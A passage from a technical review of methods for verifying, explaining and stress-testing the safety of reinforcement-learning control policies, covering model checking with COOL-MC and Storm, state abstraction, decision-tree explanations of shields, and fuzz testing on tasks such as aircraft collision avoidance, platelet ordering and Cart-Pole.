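| After querying Near (brakes) | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Close fails before any query, because even the best policy stays safe from there only half the time. The program still queries it, since the answer affects the states that lead to it. The query shows that the policy keeps its speed in Close, so keeping speed in Near would mean a certain crash, and the rank of Near rises from 0.45 to 0.9. A second query shows that the policy brakes in Near, which settles that state at 0.9. The pessimistic estimate for Far also rises to 0.9 and meets the requirement. Two queries are therefore enough to assess all three states, without querying Far.

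In larger models, a wrong answer also raises the ranks of the states before it. The program works backward from each hazard until it has mapped the whole region where the policy fails.

Pranger and colleagues first tried this on a robot that has to cross a 7-by-7 grid without entering lava surrounded by slippery tiles. With four orientations in each cell, the model has 196 states. The policy had to avoid the lava with certainty. After five rounds and 33 queries, the program had classified 145 states as safe and 51 as failing. When it chose states at random, it had to query nearly all of them.

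That policy had always started from the same position in training. A second policy, trained from random starting positions, passed in every state from which safety could be guaranteed, and one round was enough to prove it. The first policy probably had too little training in the states where it failed.

In a larger test, a drone had to fly to a goal between buildings in gusty wind. The model has 25,517 states, and the required probability of staying safe was 0.95. Another research group had computed five policies, one for each level of wind noise, with a method designed for safety. At the three lowest levels, the program proved that the policies met the requirement from every state where any policy could. At the two highest, it found 15 and 775 states, respectively, from which the policy failed the requirement but a better one would have met it.

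Random test flights could not have separated these cases. They produced 613 failed tests at the second-highest noise level, but a failed test does not show whether a better policy could have prevented the failure. Ranking the states also cut the analysis time at the lowest noise level to about four and a half minutes, from half an hour when the program chose its queries at random.

The method needs a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Pranger and colleagues leave policies that choose at random to future work.

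### Testing clusters instead of single states

For the video game Atari Skiing, the model has about 2.2 million states, which describe the skier's position, tilt and speed. The requirement was to hit no trees or poles within 200 steps. Even the high-ranking states were too many to test individually, so Pranger and colleagues grouped those with a rank above 0.8 into clusters of similar states. They tested a random 20% of each cluster by running the policy from those states. The program marked the whole cluster as safe if every test passed, and as failing otherwise.

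With an average cluster size of 25, this took up to five times fewer tests than testing every high-ranking state. Larger clusters reduced the number of tests less, because a single failure marked more states as unsafe and led to more testing around them. The skier avoided collisions unless it started too close to an obstacle. The total running time fell from 127 minutes to 86, a smaller reduction than in the number of tests, partly because the program still had to compute the estimates.

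Clustering gives up the formal guarantee that a state that passes is safe in the model. That guarantee holds because the pessimistic estimate assumes the worst about every unqueried state. With clustering, the program counts an untested state as safe because its neighbours passed, even though a neural network may act differently in similar states. If one state in a cluster of 25 fails and the program tests five, it misses the failure with probability 0.8. If three states fail, it still misses all of them about half the time. Isolated failures are the most likely to be missed, and ordinary testing tends to miss them too.

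### Explaining the categories with decision trees

A complete list of risks is hard for a person to use. A shield is usually a lookup table of permitted actions, and Rieder and colleagues' table for one highway task has 232,216 entries. They summarise such tables with decision trees, which sort states by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the nearest hole is more than one step away.

A top-level tree assigns each state to one of the four categories. The learning program adds questions until every leaf, or end point, contains states of only one category, so the tree reproduces the computed categories without error. For each leaf with critical or dangerous states, a second-level tree shows which actions the shield permits.

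If an operator wants to know why the shield blocks an action, the program builds a third tree from possible sequences of events. Each sequence begins with the blocked action, continues with the safest available actions and still ends in harm. The program adds the most probable sequences first and stops when their combined probability reaches the threshold. If the blocked action is keeping speed in Near and ε = 0.2, one sequence is enough. In that sequence, the car enters Close, brakes and crashes, with probability 0.5.

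Rieder and colleagues tested the trees on three kinds of task. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes and slips in a wrong direction on 5% of its moves. With a threshold of 0.075, the shield blocked a move north from one position because the sequences in the third tree led to a hole with probability 0.08. In the highway task, a car has to stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles, and in the taxiing task, an aircraft has to stay close to the centreline. The shields for the highway and taxiing tasks accept no risk at all. Their sizes, in table entries or in tree nodes (questions and leaves together), are:

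| Task | Shield as a table | Shield as one tree | Top-level tree | Average second-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
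| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Splitting the explanation into levels helps most when the car can change its speed, because a single tree is already small when the speed is fixed. Individual trees can also be much larger than average. On the two-lane highway with variable speed, one second-level tree has 81 nodes. For the largest task, the paper's appendix gives somewhat different sizes, with just under 70 nodes for the top-level tree and an average of 36 for the second level.

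Much of the compression comes from questions that people supplied, such as how much distance remains before the car has to act. Rieder and colleagues say that one more well-chosen question would shrink the largest tree drastically, but that finding it takes detailed knowledge of the task. The trees also grow when hazards are close together. In Frozen Lake, they stayed small even on large grids when holes covered 4% of the grid, but grew when holes covered 20%, because tiles between several holes can be dangerous instead of critical, which makes the boundary harder to describe.

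Rieder and colleagues measure clarity only by tree size and leave a user study to future work. A tree with 57 nodes contains 28 questions, but a person looking up one state answers only those along a single path. That is probably manageable for an engineer at a desk but too slow for an operator during an emergency.

### Checking one trained policy exactly

Engineers who care about only one policy and its usual starting states can leave out the states that the policy never reaches. The tool COOL-MC begins at the starting state, queries the policy for its action and adds every state that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The model checker Storm then computes the exact failure probability. If a car's policy brakes in Far, the model would contain only Far and Stopped.

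Three studies apply the tool to different tasks. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, examines a policy that schedules repairs for three bridges. A second paper with the same main title, *COOL-MC* (2026), covers a policy that orders a regional blood bank's platelets, which are blood cells for transfusion that keep for only a few days. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, examines sepsis treatment in intensive care.

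| Harm | States in the full model | States the policy reaches | Failure probability | Minimal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platelets run out within 200 steps | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 2.9% | about 0.00000003% |
| A bridge fails within 20 years | 156,579 | 27,856 | 3.55% | 0% |
| A sepsis patient dies | 717 | 717 | 12.49% | 12.49% |

Almost all of the risk in the first two cases comes from the policy. The sepsis policy does as well as any policy can in its model, as expected, because a shield replaced every suboptimal action during its training. The share of states that can be left out because the policy never reaches them also varies. The platelet policy reaches 0.3% of the states in its model, and the sepsis policy reaches all of them.

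Engineers can also use an exact model to answer more detailed questions, such as how much warning they would get before a failure. In about half of the platelet shortages, the stock falls from at least five units to zero in a single step. A requirement to alert staff when the stock drops below five units would give no warning of these shortages, so engineers would also need a rule about ordering.

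To find out why the bridge policy fails, Gross gave it a false date, so that it always acted as if it were in the last four years of the 20-year planning period. This raised the failure probability from 3.55% to 7.5%. The policy had learned to save on repairs towards the end, because a collapse after year 20 does not reduce its reward.

The sepsis policy may have a weakness despite its perfect result. In 93.4% of states, the dose of fluid given in the previous four hours influenced its decision more than any other input. Gross suspects that the policy continues or adjusts the last dose without giving much weight to the condition of the patient's organs. This works in the model but could fail with other patients.

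Some policies choose their actions at random, and checking only the most probable action can then give a completely wrong answer. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, weight each transition by the policy's own probabilities:

P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a)

If the braking car braked in Near only 99% of the time, it would enter Close with probability 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.109. Gross and Spieker tested a policy in a version of Crazy Climber, a game where the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. The probability of a collision was 0 when they checked only the policy's most probable actions, but 1 when they included all the actions it might take. The calculation has no time limit, so even rare wrong moves can eventually make a collision certain. The full check took 22 minutes, about nine times as long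 as the simplified one.

Model checking can also supply the states for a study of the network itself. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* measures which neurons tend to be active together. For a taxi policy that is certain to complete two trips, the researchers collected the 206 relevant states and called 22 of them critical because the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value was at least 100. The groups of neurons with correlated activity overlapped by 93% between critical and non-critical states.

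This suggests that the network has no separate part for critical decisions that a monitor could watch, though 22 states are few for estimating so many correlations. The analysis also ranked the inputs by importance. For the two-trip task, the top-ranked inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of completed trips. When the researchers disconnected them, the probability of completing both trips fell from 1 to 0.25, so the policy evidently depends on these inputs.

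COOL-MC requires a finite number of states and actions, so engineers must first divide continuous quantities such as speed into ranges. The policy must also decide from the present state alone. If it uses earlier observations, they have to become part of the state, which makes the model larger. If the model is too large for an exact calculation, a program can sample runs from it instead. According to *RECREG* (2026), an estimate from at least ln(2/δ)/(2t²) runs lies within t of the exact value with confidence 1 − δ. Keeping the error within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs.

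### Every verdict holds for the model only

All of these results are exact for a model that someone wrote down or estimated from data. If the braking car slid from Near into Close half the time instead of one time in ten, Near would be dangerous and Far would be critical at the same threshold of 0.2.

Small model errors can add up over a long horizon. For a model learned from data, *RECREG* bounds the error in the computed failure probability by the error in the model, a result closely related to the simulation lemma. In a simple form, if the model assigns at most a fraction α of the probability to the wrong next states at each step, the failure probability over H steps is off by at most Hα. With α = 0.0001 and H = 200, the error can reach two percentage points, which is most of the 2.9% failure probability calculated for the platelet policy.

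The three COOL-MC models all simplify reality. The bridge model uses invented decay rates. The platelet model caps demand at 20 units a day although the store can hold 30, so its tiny minimal risk is weak evidence about the risk at a real blood bank. The sepsis model groups patients into 716 conditions and takes its probabilities from hospital records from 2001 to 2012, so confounding can also affect it. Its developers warn against using it to guide medical practice.

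Rieder and colleagues' shield was set to allow no risk of a collision, but the car still crashed a few times during training on the three-lane highway with variable speed, because the model did not match the simulator exactly.

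## How can a continuous state space be analysed in groups?

Exact model checking needs a finite list of states, but the distance and speed of a car can take infinitely many values. Dividing each variable into 100 ranges gives 10,000 combinations for two variables and 100 million for four. Engineers therefore sort concrete states into groups, called abstract states, and analyse each group as a single state.

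There are two ways to analyse a continuous state space in groups. One is to enclose everything that the system could do from each group. This gives an upper bound on the risk, but the bound can be far too high. The other is to cluster the states that the policy visited in recorded runs. This gives an estimate of the risk, which can hide a dangerous state.

### What merging does to the risk

Suppose an engineer merges Near and Close into one abstract state. In 1,000 runs from Far, the braking car passes through Near 1,000 times and through Close about 100 times. Weighted by these visits, the average failure probability of the group is

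(1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1) / 1.1 ≈ 0.18

If the acceptable risk is 0.2, the group's average risk of 0.18 is within the limit, even though the policy always crashes from Close. Recording more runs would not change this, because 0.18 is the correct average.

A worst-case analysis assumes that the car could be anywhere in the group, so it gives a bound of 1. That is right for Close but much too high for Near. The error also affects earlier states. Far always leads into the group, so its bound rises to 1 as well, although its true failure probability is 0.1.

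One can also average the transition probabilities first and then calculate the risk. If Near and Close count equally, the merged state leads to Stopped with probability 0.45, back to itself with probability 0.05 and to Crashed with probability 0.5. Its failure probability x satisfies x = 0.5 + 0.05x, so x is about 0.53. This is too high for Near and too low for Close.

*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of averaging can err in either direction and compares it with two safer constructions. An interval model gives each transition a range of probabilities, and a game model lets an opponent choose the concrete state within the group. Both produce a best and a worst value that always enclose the true one. For the merged braking states these values are 0 and 1, so they give no information about the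 risk. But unlike an average, the wide gap shows the engineer that the group is too coarse.

Schmidt and colleagues also look for better groups. Their program finds conditions sufficient for a good or bad outcome, such as an electric taxi having some charge left and standing at a charging station, and merges the states that meet the same conditions. The taxi model grows from 93 states on a 3-by-3 grid to about 10 million on a 100-by-100 grid. The program currently has to solve the whole model to find the conditions, which removes much of the benefit of grouping. However, conditions found in a small version of a model often worked in a larger one.

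### From regions to an upper bound

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an early worst-case method called MOSAIC. It takes a trained network, the equations of the environment and a list of possible faults with their probabilities. In their experiments, the fault was a "sticky" action, which the controller carries out twice with probability 0.2. The method has five steps:

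1. **Draw the regions.** Each abstract state is a box, meaning a range for every variable, such as a distance of 4 to 6 metres and a speed of 10 to 12 metres per second.
2. **Find the network's actions.** For each action, the program adds a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network takes that action and positive where it does not. It then calculates limits on this output for the whole box. If the upper limit is below zero, the network takes the action everywhere in the box. If the lower limit is above zero, it takes the action nowhere. Otherwise, the program halves the box along its longest side and repeats the test on both halves.
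3. **Calculate where each part can go.** For every part and every possible fault, the program computes a new box that contains all the states the system could reach in one step. If any point in the new box is unsafe, the whole box counts as unsafe.
4. **Solve the abstract model.** The boxes now form a Markov decision process. Since the policy is fixed, the only choice left is which part of a box the system is in, and the program always assumes the worst part.
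5. **Refine.** If the bound for a starting box is above the acceptable risk, the program splits the box and recalculates, until every box passes or the boxes reach a minimum size.

Suppose the braking car's network brakes just above 5 metres and keeps speed below that. The test in the second step is undecided for a box from 4 to 6 metres. After one split, the car keeps speed in the lower half and brakes in the upper half.

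For a box G with parts G₁, G₂ and so on, the bound for h steps is

U_h(G) = maxⱼ Σ P(G′ | Gⱼ) · U_{h−1}(G′)

where U is 1 for unsafe boxes and U₀ is 0 for all others. The real state always lies in one of the parts, so the worst part is at least as dangerous. Repeating this argument for every step shows that F_H(s) ≤ U_H(G) for every state s in G. One calculation therefore covers infinitely many starting states, which no number of rollouts can do.

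Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum with two variables and on Cart-Pole with four. Each network had three layers of 64 neurons. For the pendulum, the model grew to about 225,000 abstract states after 50 refinements, and the analysis took roughly 50 minutes. Cart-Pole needed up to 75,000 abstract states and 30 minutes. In both tasks, MOSAIC found starting regions with a bound at or close to zero.

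These results cover only seven time steps, while a training run could last 1,000. A longer horizon is difficult because the states reachable from a box rarely form another box. The program has to enclose them in a larger box, which includes states the system cannot reach, and this excess accumulates with each step.

### Policies that choose at random

A policy that picks its actions at random might brake with probability 0.6 at one end of a region and 0.9 at the other, so splitting the region cannot produce parts where the policy always takes the same action. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses an interval model for such policies. The method calculates the lowest and highest probability of each action within a region, then computes the failure bound from the worst values in these ranges. It splits a region if the range for any action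 is wider than a chosen limit.

The next table shows how much computation this takes for a cruise control policy that must not hit the car in front within seven steps. To save time, the program can merge a new region into an earlier one that contains it. Octagons are regions whose sides can also run diagonally, so they fit the reachable states more closely than boxes.

| Regions | Widest range allowed | Merging | Abstract states | Bound on failure | Minutes |
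|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Boxes | 0.5 | no | 8,395 | 0.17 | 64 |
| Boxes | 0.33 | no | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |

All four bounds are valid for the same policy. Using six times the computing time lowers the bound from 0.62 to 0.040, and using a better shape lowers it further and saves time.

In another task, the policy had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. The upper bound was 0.63 with boxes and merging, and 0 with octagons, which took three minutes longer. The policy was therefore safe in the model, and the 0.63 came entirely from imprecision in the analysis. A high upper bound is a reason to refine the groups before concluding that the policy is unsafe.

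### Deciding which groups to split

Splitting every region equally wastes most of the effort. For example, Close has to be separate, but Far and Near could stay together because the braking car's failure probability is 0.1 in both, and a worst-case calculation for the merged pair also gives 0.1.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into two splitting rules and applies them to aircraft collision avoidance. The paper's networks are loosely based on ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of nearby aircraft. ACAS X looks up its advice in a very large table, which an optimisation program computed in advance. A neural network trained to imitate such a table takes about a thousandth of the storage, but its advice may differ from the table's in some states.

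Every second, the network chooses one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Its inputs are the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft and the time until they come close horizontally. Each previous advisory has a separate network. The unsafe states are near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

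Katz and colleagues divide the inputs into cells and use a verification tool to find every advisory that the network might give in each cell. The bound for a cell c is

P(c) = maxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ · max P(c′)

where a runs over the possible advisories, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th outcome, and the inner maximum covers all cells c′ that this outcome could lead to. Each maximum can make the bound too high, so each gets its own splitting rule:

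- Split a cell if one outcome can lead to cells with very different bounds.
- Split a cell if its possible advisories lead to very different bounds.

They first tried the rules on a simplified version in which the other aircraft always descends at 90 feet per second. The bounds below are for encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft come close.

| Where the program splits cells | Cells | Seconds | Highest bound |
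|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the advisory changes | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| Also where outcomes differ by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
| Also where outcomes differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| Also where outcomes differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| The same, and where advisories differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

Knowing exactly where the network changes its advice is useless here without the first rule. The second rule adds little and quadruples the running time. Even so, the finest division has about a twentieth of the 236 million cells that a uniform grid would need. Most of the small cells lie in a narrow band where a collision is imminent, so engineers can see from the division itself where the critical region is.

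The full version took about 10 days on nine processor cores. The highest bound was 0.0605, for an encounter in which both aircraft are descending fast and the other aircraft is about 660 feet below. For level flight it was 0.0473. The bounds were slightly higher than estimates from 1,000 simulations per starting point, as they should be, and followed the same pattern.

The 6% chance of a near collision is for the worst starting cell, under a pessimistic model in which the aircraft accelerates against its advisory 20% of the time. Early in the project, the analysis also revealed an error in the code that generated the policy, which the team says it could easily have overlooked.

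### What 2025 and 2026 have added

The clearest gains in speed are for single decisions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares programs that list all the regions where a network gives a forbidden output. For a vertical collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP found 90.8% of the forbidden regions in 12.8 seconds, and RF-ProVe found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. That is fast enough to use after every round of training, but missing about a tenth of the dangerous regions would considerably weaken a safety argument.

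Such programs check whether the network gives a forbidden output at the current step, so someone has to specify which outputs are wrong in which states. They do not calculate what happens over the following steps. That problem is harder, and Marzari and colleagues call scalability its main bottleneck and note that researchers still lack standard benchmarks for it.

The test cases are also still small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark dating from 2017, with 45 collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons each. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses networks from the same set and bounds the probability that a network wrongly reports no conflict, again for one decision at a time.

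For analysis over several steps, progress has come mainly from tighter bounds and weaker assumptions. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) divides the two variables of Mountain-Car into 1,008 tiles, which takes about 300 seconds, and names scalability as its most obvious limitation. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) tightens interval models by also limiting the total probability of clusters of regions. Suppose a gust can carry a drone into either of two dangerous regions, with a probability of up to 0.1 each but at most 0.12 in total. Separate intervals would allow a total of 0.2, but a limit on the cluster caps it at 0.12.

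MOSAIC and the collision-avoidance analysis both require a known model of the motion. *DARSY* (2026) presents a tool that instead builds an interval model from samples, although it uses the model to compute a new controller rather than to check a trained network. For each region and action, a first batch of samples shows which regions the system is likely to reach. A second, independent batch gives an interval for the probability of reaching each one. The tool assigns the remaining probability to an artificial state that counts as a failure, so missing a region can only make the result more pessimistic.

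All the intervals have to be correct at the same time, so the tool divides the permitted chance of error, β, by the number of intervals. By the formula for failure-free rollouts, bounding a million probabilities at 0.01 simultaneously with 99% confidence takes 1,833 samples each, only about six times the 299 needed for a single one at 95%. The number of regions adds much more to the total sampling than the confidence level does.

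Engineers can also design the controller so that it needs less proof. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid of a network and a lookup table for collision avoidance. A verification tool checks, box by box, whether all of the network's possible advisories agree with the table. The network replaces the table in the boxes where they agree, and the system keeps the table entries for the rest. In an earlier study of horizontal manoeuvres, the network took up more storage than the remaining table. This design guarantees only that the hybrid is as good as the table, so engineers still have to show that the table is safe.

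### Clustering what the policy did

The second way of building groups starts from recorded runs and needs no equations. Pranger and colleagues clustered similar states to reduce the number of tests, but clusters can also summarise a policy for a human reader. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) builds on CAPS, an earlier tool that draws a policy as a graph. A clustering program groups similar states, and each group gets an English description built from statements the user supplies. Arrows between the groups show the policy's actions and how often each action leads to each group.

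xSRL adds two numbers to every group, the expected task reward and the expected cost of safety violations. The second number comes from a safety critic trained on the finished policy. If the system has a separate safety policy that can take over, the arrows also show which of the two policies made most of the decisions in that group. A user can thus follow a typical run through the graph and see where the risk rises and whether the safety policy responds. Testers can also use such a graph to steer a search for failures.

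Both additions can suffer from the averaging error. A group's risk is the mean over its concrete states, so a group made up of Near and Close would have a risk of 0.18, ignoring discounting. If a safety policy took over only in Close, the arrow would still be labelled "task decision", because the ordinary policy makes ten out of eleven decisions in the group.

Shefin and colleagues call a state safety-critical if at least one action the policy takes there has an estimated risk above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, Close qualifies when the engineer looks at states individually, but the merged group does not. Near does not qualify either way, although a wrong action there would have serious consequences. The definition covers states where the policy is already in danger, but can miss states where the policy avoids danger by choosing correctly.

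To measure how well the graph matches the policy, Shefin and colleagues ran several versions of an agent that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The graph correctly predicted the original agent's action in 63.4% of steps. For three versions with added safety mechanisms, it was correct in only 32% to 34%. The paper's introduction reports an error of less than 33.5% in the risk estimates, but that holds for only one of the five cases tested. In the other four, the error was between 43% and 63%.

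They also asked 270 people what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach its goal. Participants saw the two numbers for selected states, the graph alone, or the graph with the numbers. Participants then had to pick the safer of two agents. The last column averages the results for the three safety mechanisms.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unsafe agents | Correct answers, safe agents | Picked the safer agent |
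|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Graph only | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| Graph with numbers | 60% | 77% | 81% |

The graph clearly helped. Adding the risk estimates made no difference for unsafe agents, the ones a safety reviewer most needs to understand, and the small gain for safe agents could be chance. The graph is therefore a good way to get an overview of a policy, but its risk estimates are too inaccurate to set a threshold in a requirement.

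### Sets of states that most runs never leave

Recorded runs can also show which states deserve the most testing. *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies* (Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz, 2023) defines a safe zone as a small set of states that most runs never leave. Its escape probability is the chance that a run enters a state outside the set. For the braking car starting in Far, the set of Far, Near and Stopped has an escape probability of 0.1, and every run that escapes enters Close.

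Picking the most visited states does not work well, because a run counts as covered only if all of its states are in the set. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a simplified office program that keeps the most popular 90% of functions but leaves out the one for saving a file. Finding the smallest set for a given escape probability ρ is NP-hard, even for runs of two steps, so they approximate it.

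The program draws one run at a time. If the run contains m states that are not yet in the set, the program adds them with probability 1/m and otherwise discards the run. It therefore seldom adds long detours through unusual states. The program stops once the estimated escape probability falls to about 2ρ. After several repetitions, the smallest set found is very probably at most slightly more than twice the minimum size and has an escape probability of little more than 2ρ. The method needs only sampled runs, not a model of the environment or access to the network.

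In a test on a 30-by-30 grid, 250 of the 900 states covered more than 80% of runs. With a limit of 60 states, a simpler program chose a disconnected set that contained no complete runs, while the new method still covered some.

An engineer could test such a zone thoroughly and alert an operator whenever a run leaves it. But at 80% coverage, up to one run in five would trigger an alert, so a practical zone would have to be larger. The name "safe zone" is also misleading, because the method selects states by how common they are, not by whether they are harmful. If the braking car always started in Close, the set of Close and Crashed would be a safe zone with an escape probability of 0.

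## How are dangerous states found that nobody thought to test?

In 20 recorded runs of the braking car from Far, the chance that none enters Close is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, and a rarer state could be missing from thousands of runs. Testers can instead look for failures deliberately, with a program that repeats four steps:

1. Choose a test, usually a starting state but sometimes also chance events such as gusts of wind.
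2. Run the policy.
3. Score how close the run came to harm, for example by the smallest distance to an obstacle.
4. Change the worst-scoring tests slightly and run the new versions.

Software engineers call this kind of automated testing fuzzing. The search needs a score that separates a near miss from a comfortable success. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) points out that every successful run in Cart-Pole earns the same reward. Reward alone therefore can't guide a search toward its first failure.

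### Breeding failures from earlier runs

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters promising candidates over several generations. Their tool, STARLA, groups states by their Q-values, as the later monitor SMARLA does. It starts from 1,500 random runs and favours those with a low reward, a high predicted chance of failure, or little difference between the probabilities of the policy's two preferred actions. It then creates new runs in two ways:

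- Crossover joins the beginning of one run to the end of another at a point where both pass through the same abstract state.
- Mutation slightly changes one state, such as the angle of the pole, and lets the policy continue from there.

Crossover needs no simulation, but the joined run may be impossible. STARLA therefore replays the final candidates and discards those that the policy does not follow. With the same number of simulated runs, STARLA found 2,861 failures in Cart-Pole, compared with 2,291 for random testing, and 657 in Mountain-Car, compared with 591.

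These gains of 25% and 11% were measured on weak policies. A third of the random Cart-Pole runs failed, so the test is little evidence of how well STARLA finds rare failures. The replay is also lenient, because if the policy departs from the planned run, STARLA gives it the planned state in place of the real one. Zolfagharian and colleagues compare this to sensor noise and report that the two states had a cosine distance below 0.25 in 94% of such cases in Cart-Pole. But that allows an angle of up to 41 degrees between the two state vectors, so some failures may depend on a badly wrong sensor reading.

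STARLA also uses decision trees to describe the failures it finds. One Cart-Pole rule predicts a failure if the cart gets close to the right-hand border with the pole leaning strongly to the right, and never passes through a state where it still has room to recover. The rules had a median precision of 98.75% and a recall of 98.9% on data in which half the runs failed. If the error rates stayed the same but the policy failed in only 1% of runs, fewer than half of the runs that match a rule would fail.

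### How much better than chance?

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) ran five search methods and random testing for 12 hours each on three tasks: Mountain-Car, a two-legged walking robot and the driving simulator CARLA. The last column shows the number of clusters of similar failing runs, a measure of how varied the failures were.

| Method | How it chooses tests | Mountain-Car failures | Walking robot failures | CARLA failures | Kinds of failure in CARLA |
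|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no guidance | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | fast changes to earlier tests | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | rewards failures that differ in behaviour | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | a generative network proposes tests | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | prefers unfamiliar situations | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | stops runs that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |

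Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks because it spends no time computing what to try next. MDPFuzz found the most failures on every task, but in CARLA they were nearly all alike. Its tests failed 1.4 to 2.3 times as often as random ones, a much smaller gain than Uesato and colleagues obtained with a network trained on early failures.

The counts overstate the number of separate problems because two failures count as different if their starts or paths differ at all. Many of the failures are also not safety failures. In Mountain-Car, for example, failing means not reaching the hilltop in time.

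Lin, Meng and Zheng tested policies that fail much less often, in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. Their method, PRT, starts with the settings an engineer judges hardest, such as the highest starting speed, then places each new test in the largest gap between earlier ones. The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure.

| Method | Cart-Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain-Car | Humanoid robot |
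|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Random | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |

In three of the four tasks, a rough idea of what makes the task hard was more useful than a learned guide, but it helps less with dangers that nobody expects. Some policies failed across whole blocks of neighbouring settings, and others only at isolated points. To find isolated failures, PRT depends on spreading its tests evenly.

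### Model checking first, then search

A search can also start from what a model check leaves uncertain. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, do this in three stages:

1. **Build a graph.** CAPS, the tool that xSRL extends, turns recorded runs into a graph of grouped states. A safety critic marks groups as safe or unsafe.
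2. **Check the graph.** The model checker Storm computes whether the policy reaches its goal without entering an unsafe group, with at least the required probability. If it does not, Storm returns a path through the graph that shows the violation.
3. **Search beyond the graph.** If Storm finds no violation, the program starts rollouts from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk. At each step, five networks assess how familiar the situation is. If they agree closely, the recordings probably cover it, so the program alters the state, moving it towards states where the policy's value estimates are inconsistent from one step to the next. It reports a violation when the safety critic's estimate exceeds a threshold.

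Le and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In Maze and Navigation2, which run in the physics simulator MuJoCo, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. In the third, a policy chooses insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient, whose blood glucose should stay between 65 and 105 mg/dL. They ran the search even where Storm had already found violations, with a budget of 100 runs, and compared it with DRLFuzz, which follows only estimated risk, and an uncertainty-based search, which follows only unfamiliarity.

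Storm found 5 to 11 violations per task. The combined search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2, more than either of the other methods. DRLFuzz found the most in insulin dosing, with 100.

Variety showed the opposite pattern. In insulin dosing, violating runs were on average 71.5 apart for the combined search, 35.0 for DRLFuzz and 27.8 for the uncertainty-based search. DRLFuzz's violations were about twice as varied as the combined search's in Maze (0.30 against 0.15) and Navigation2 (11.4 against 5.2). In dosing, the combined search also went much further from the recorded data, so it is probably the better choice there for finding unexpected dangers, even though it found fewer violations.

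The most useful result came after Le and colleagues added a shield that hands control to a safer policy when the estimated risk is high. The model checker Storm then found no violations in Maze or Navigation2, so an engineer relying on it alone would have approved both systems. The search still found 63 violations in Maze and 57 in Navigation2.

A reported violation is only the safety critic's estimate, and the program may have altered the state into one the policy would never reach. Engineers need to run the policy from each reported state to check whether harm follows, and also check whether a normal run can reach that state. Storm's paths need the same check, because grouping can connect states that no real run connects. The graph matched the policy's action in 83% of groups in Navigation2 but only 37% in insulin dosing.

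Le and colleagues also prove that the method misses an unsafe run with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that:

- every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a group already marked as high-risk;
- the safety critic's error stays below a fixed limit for every state and action;
- the five networks recognise unfamiliar situations, except with probability δ.

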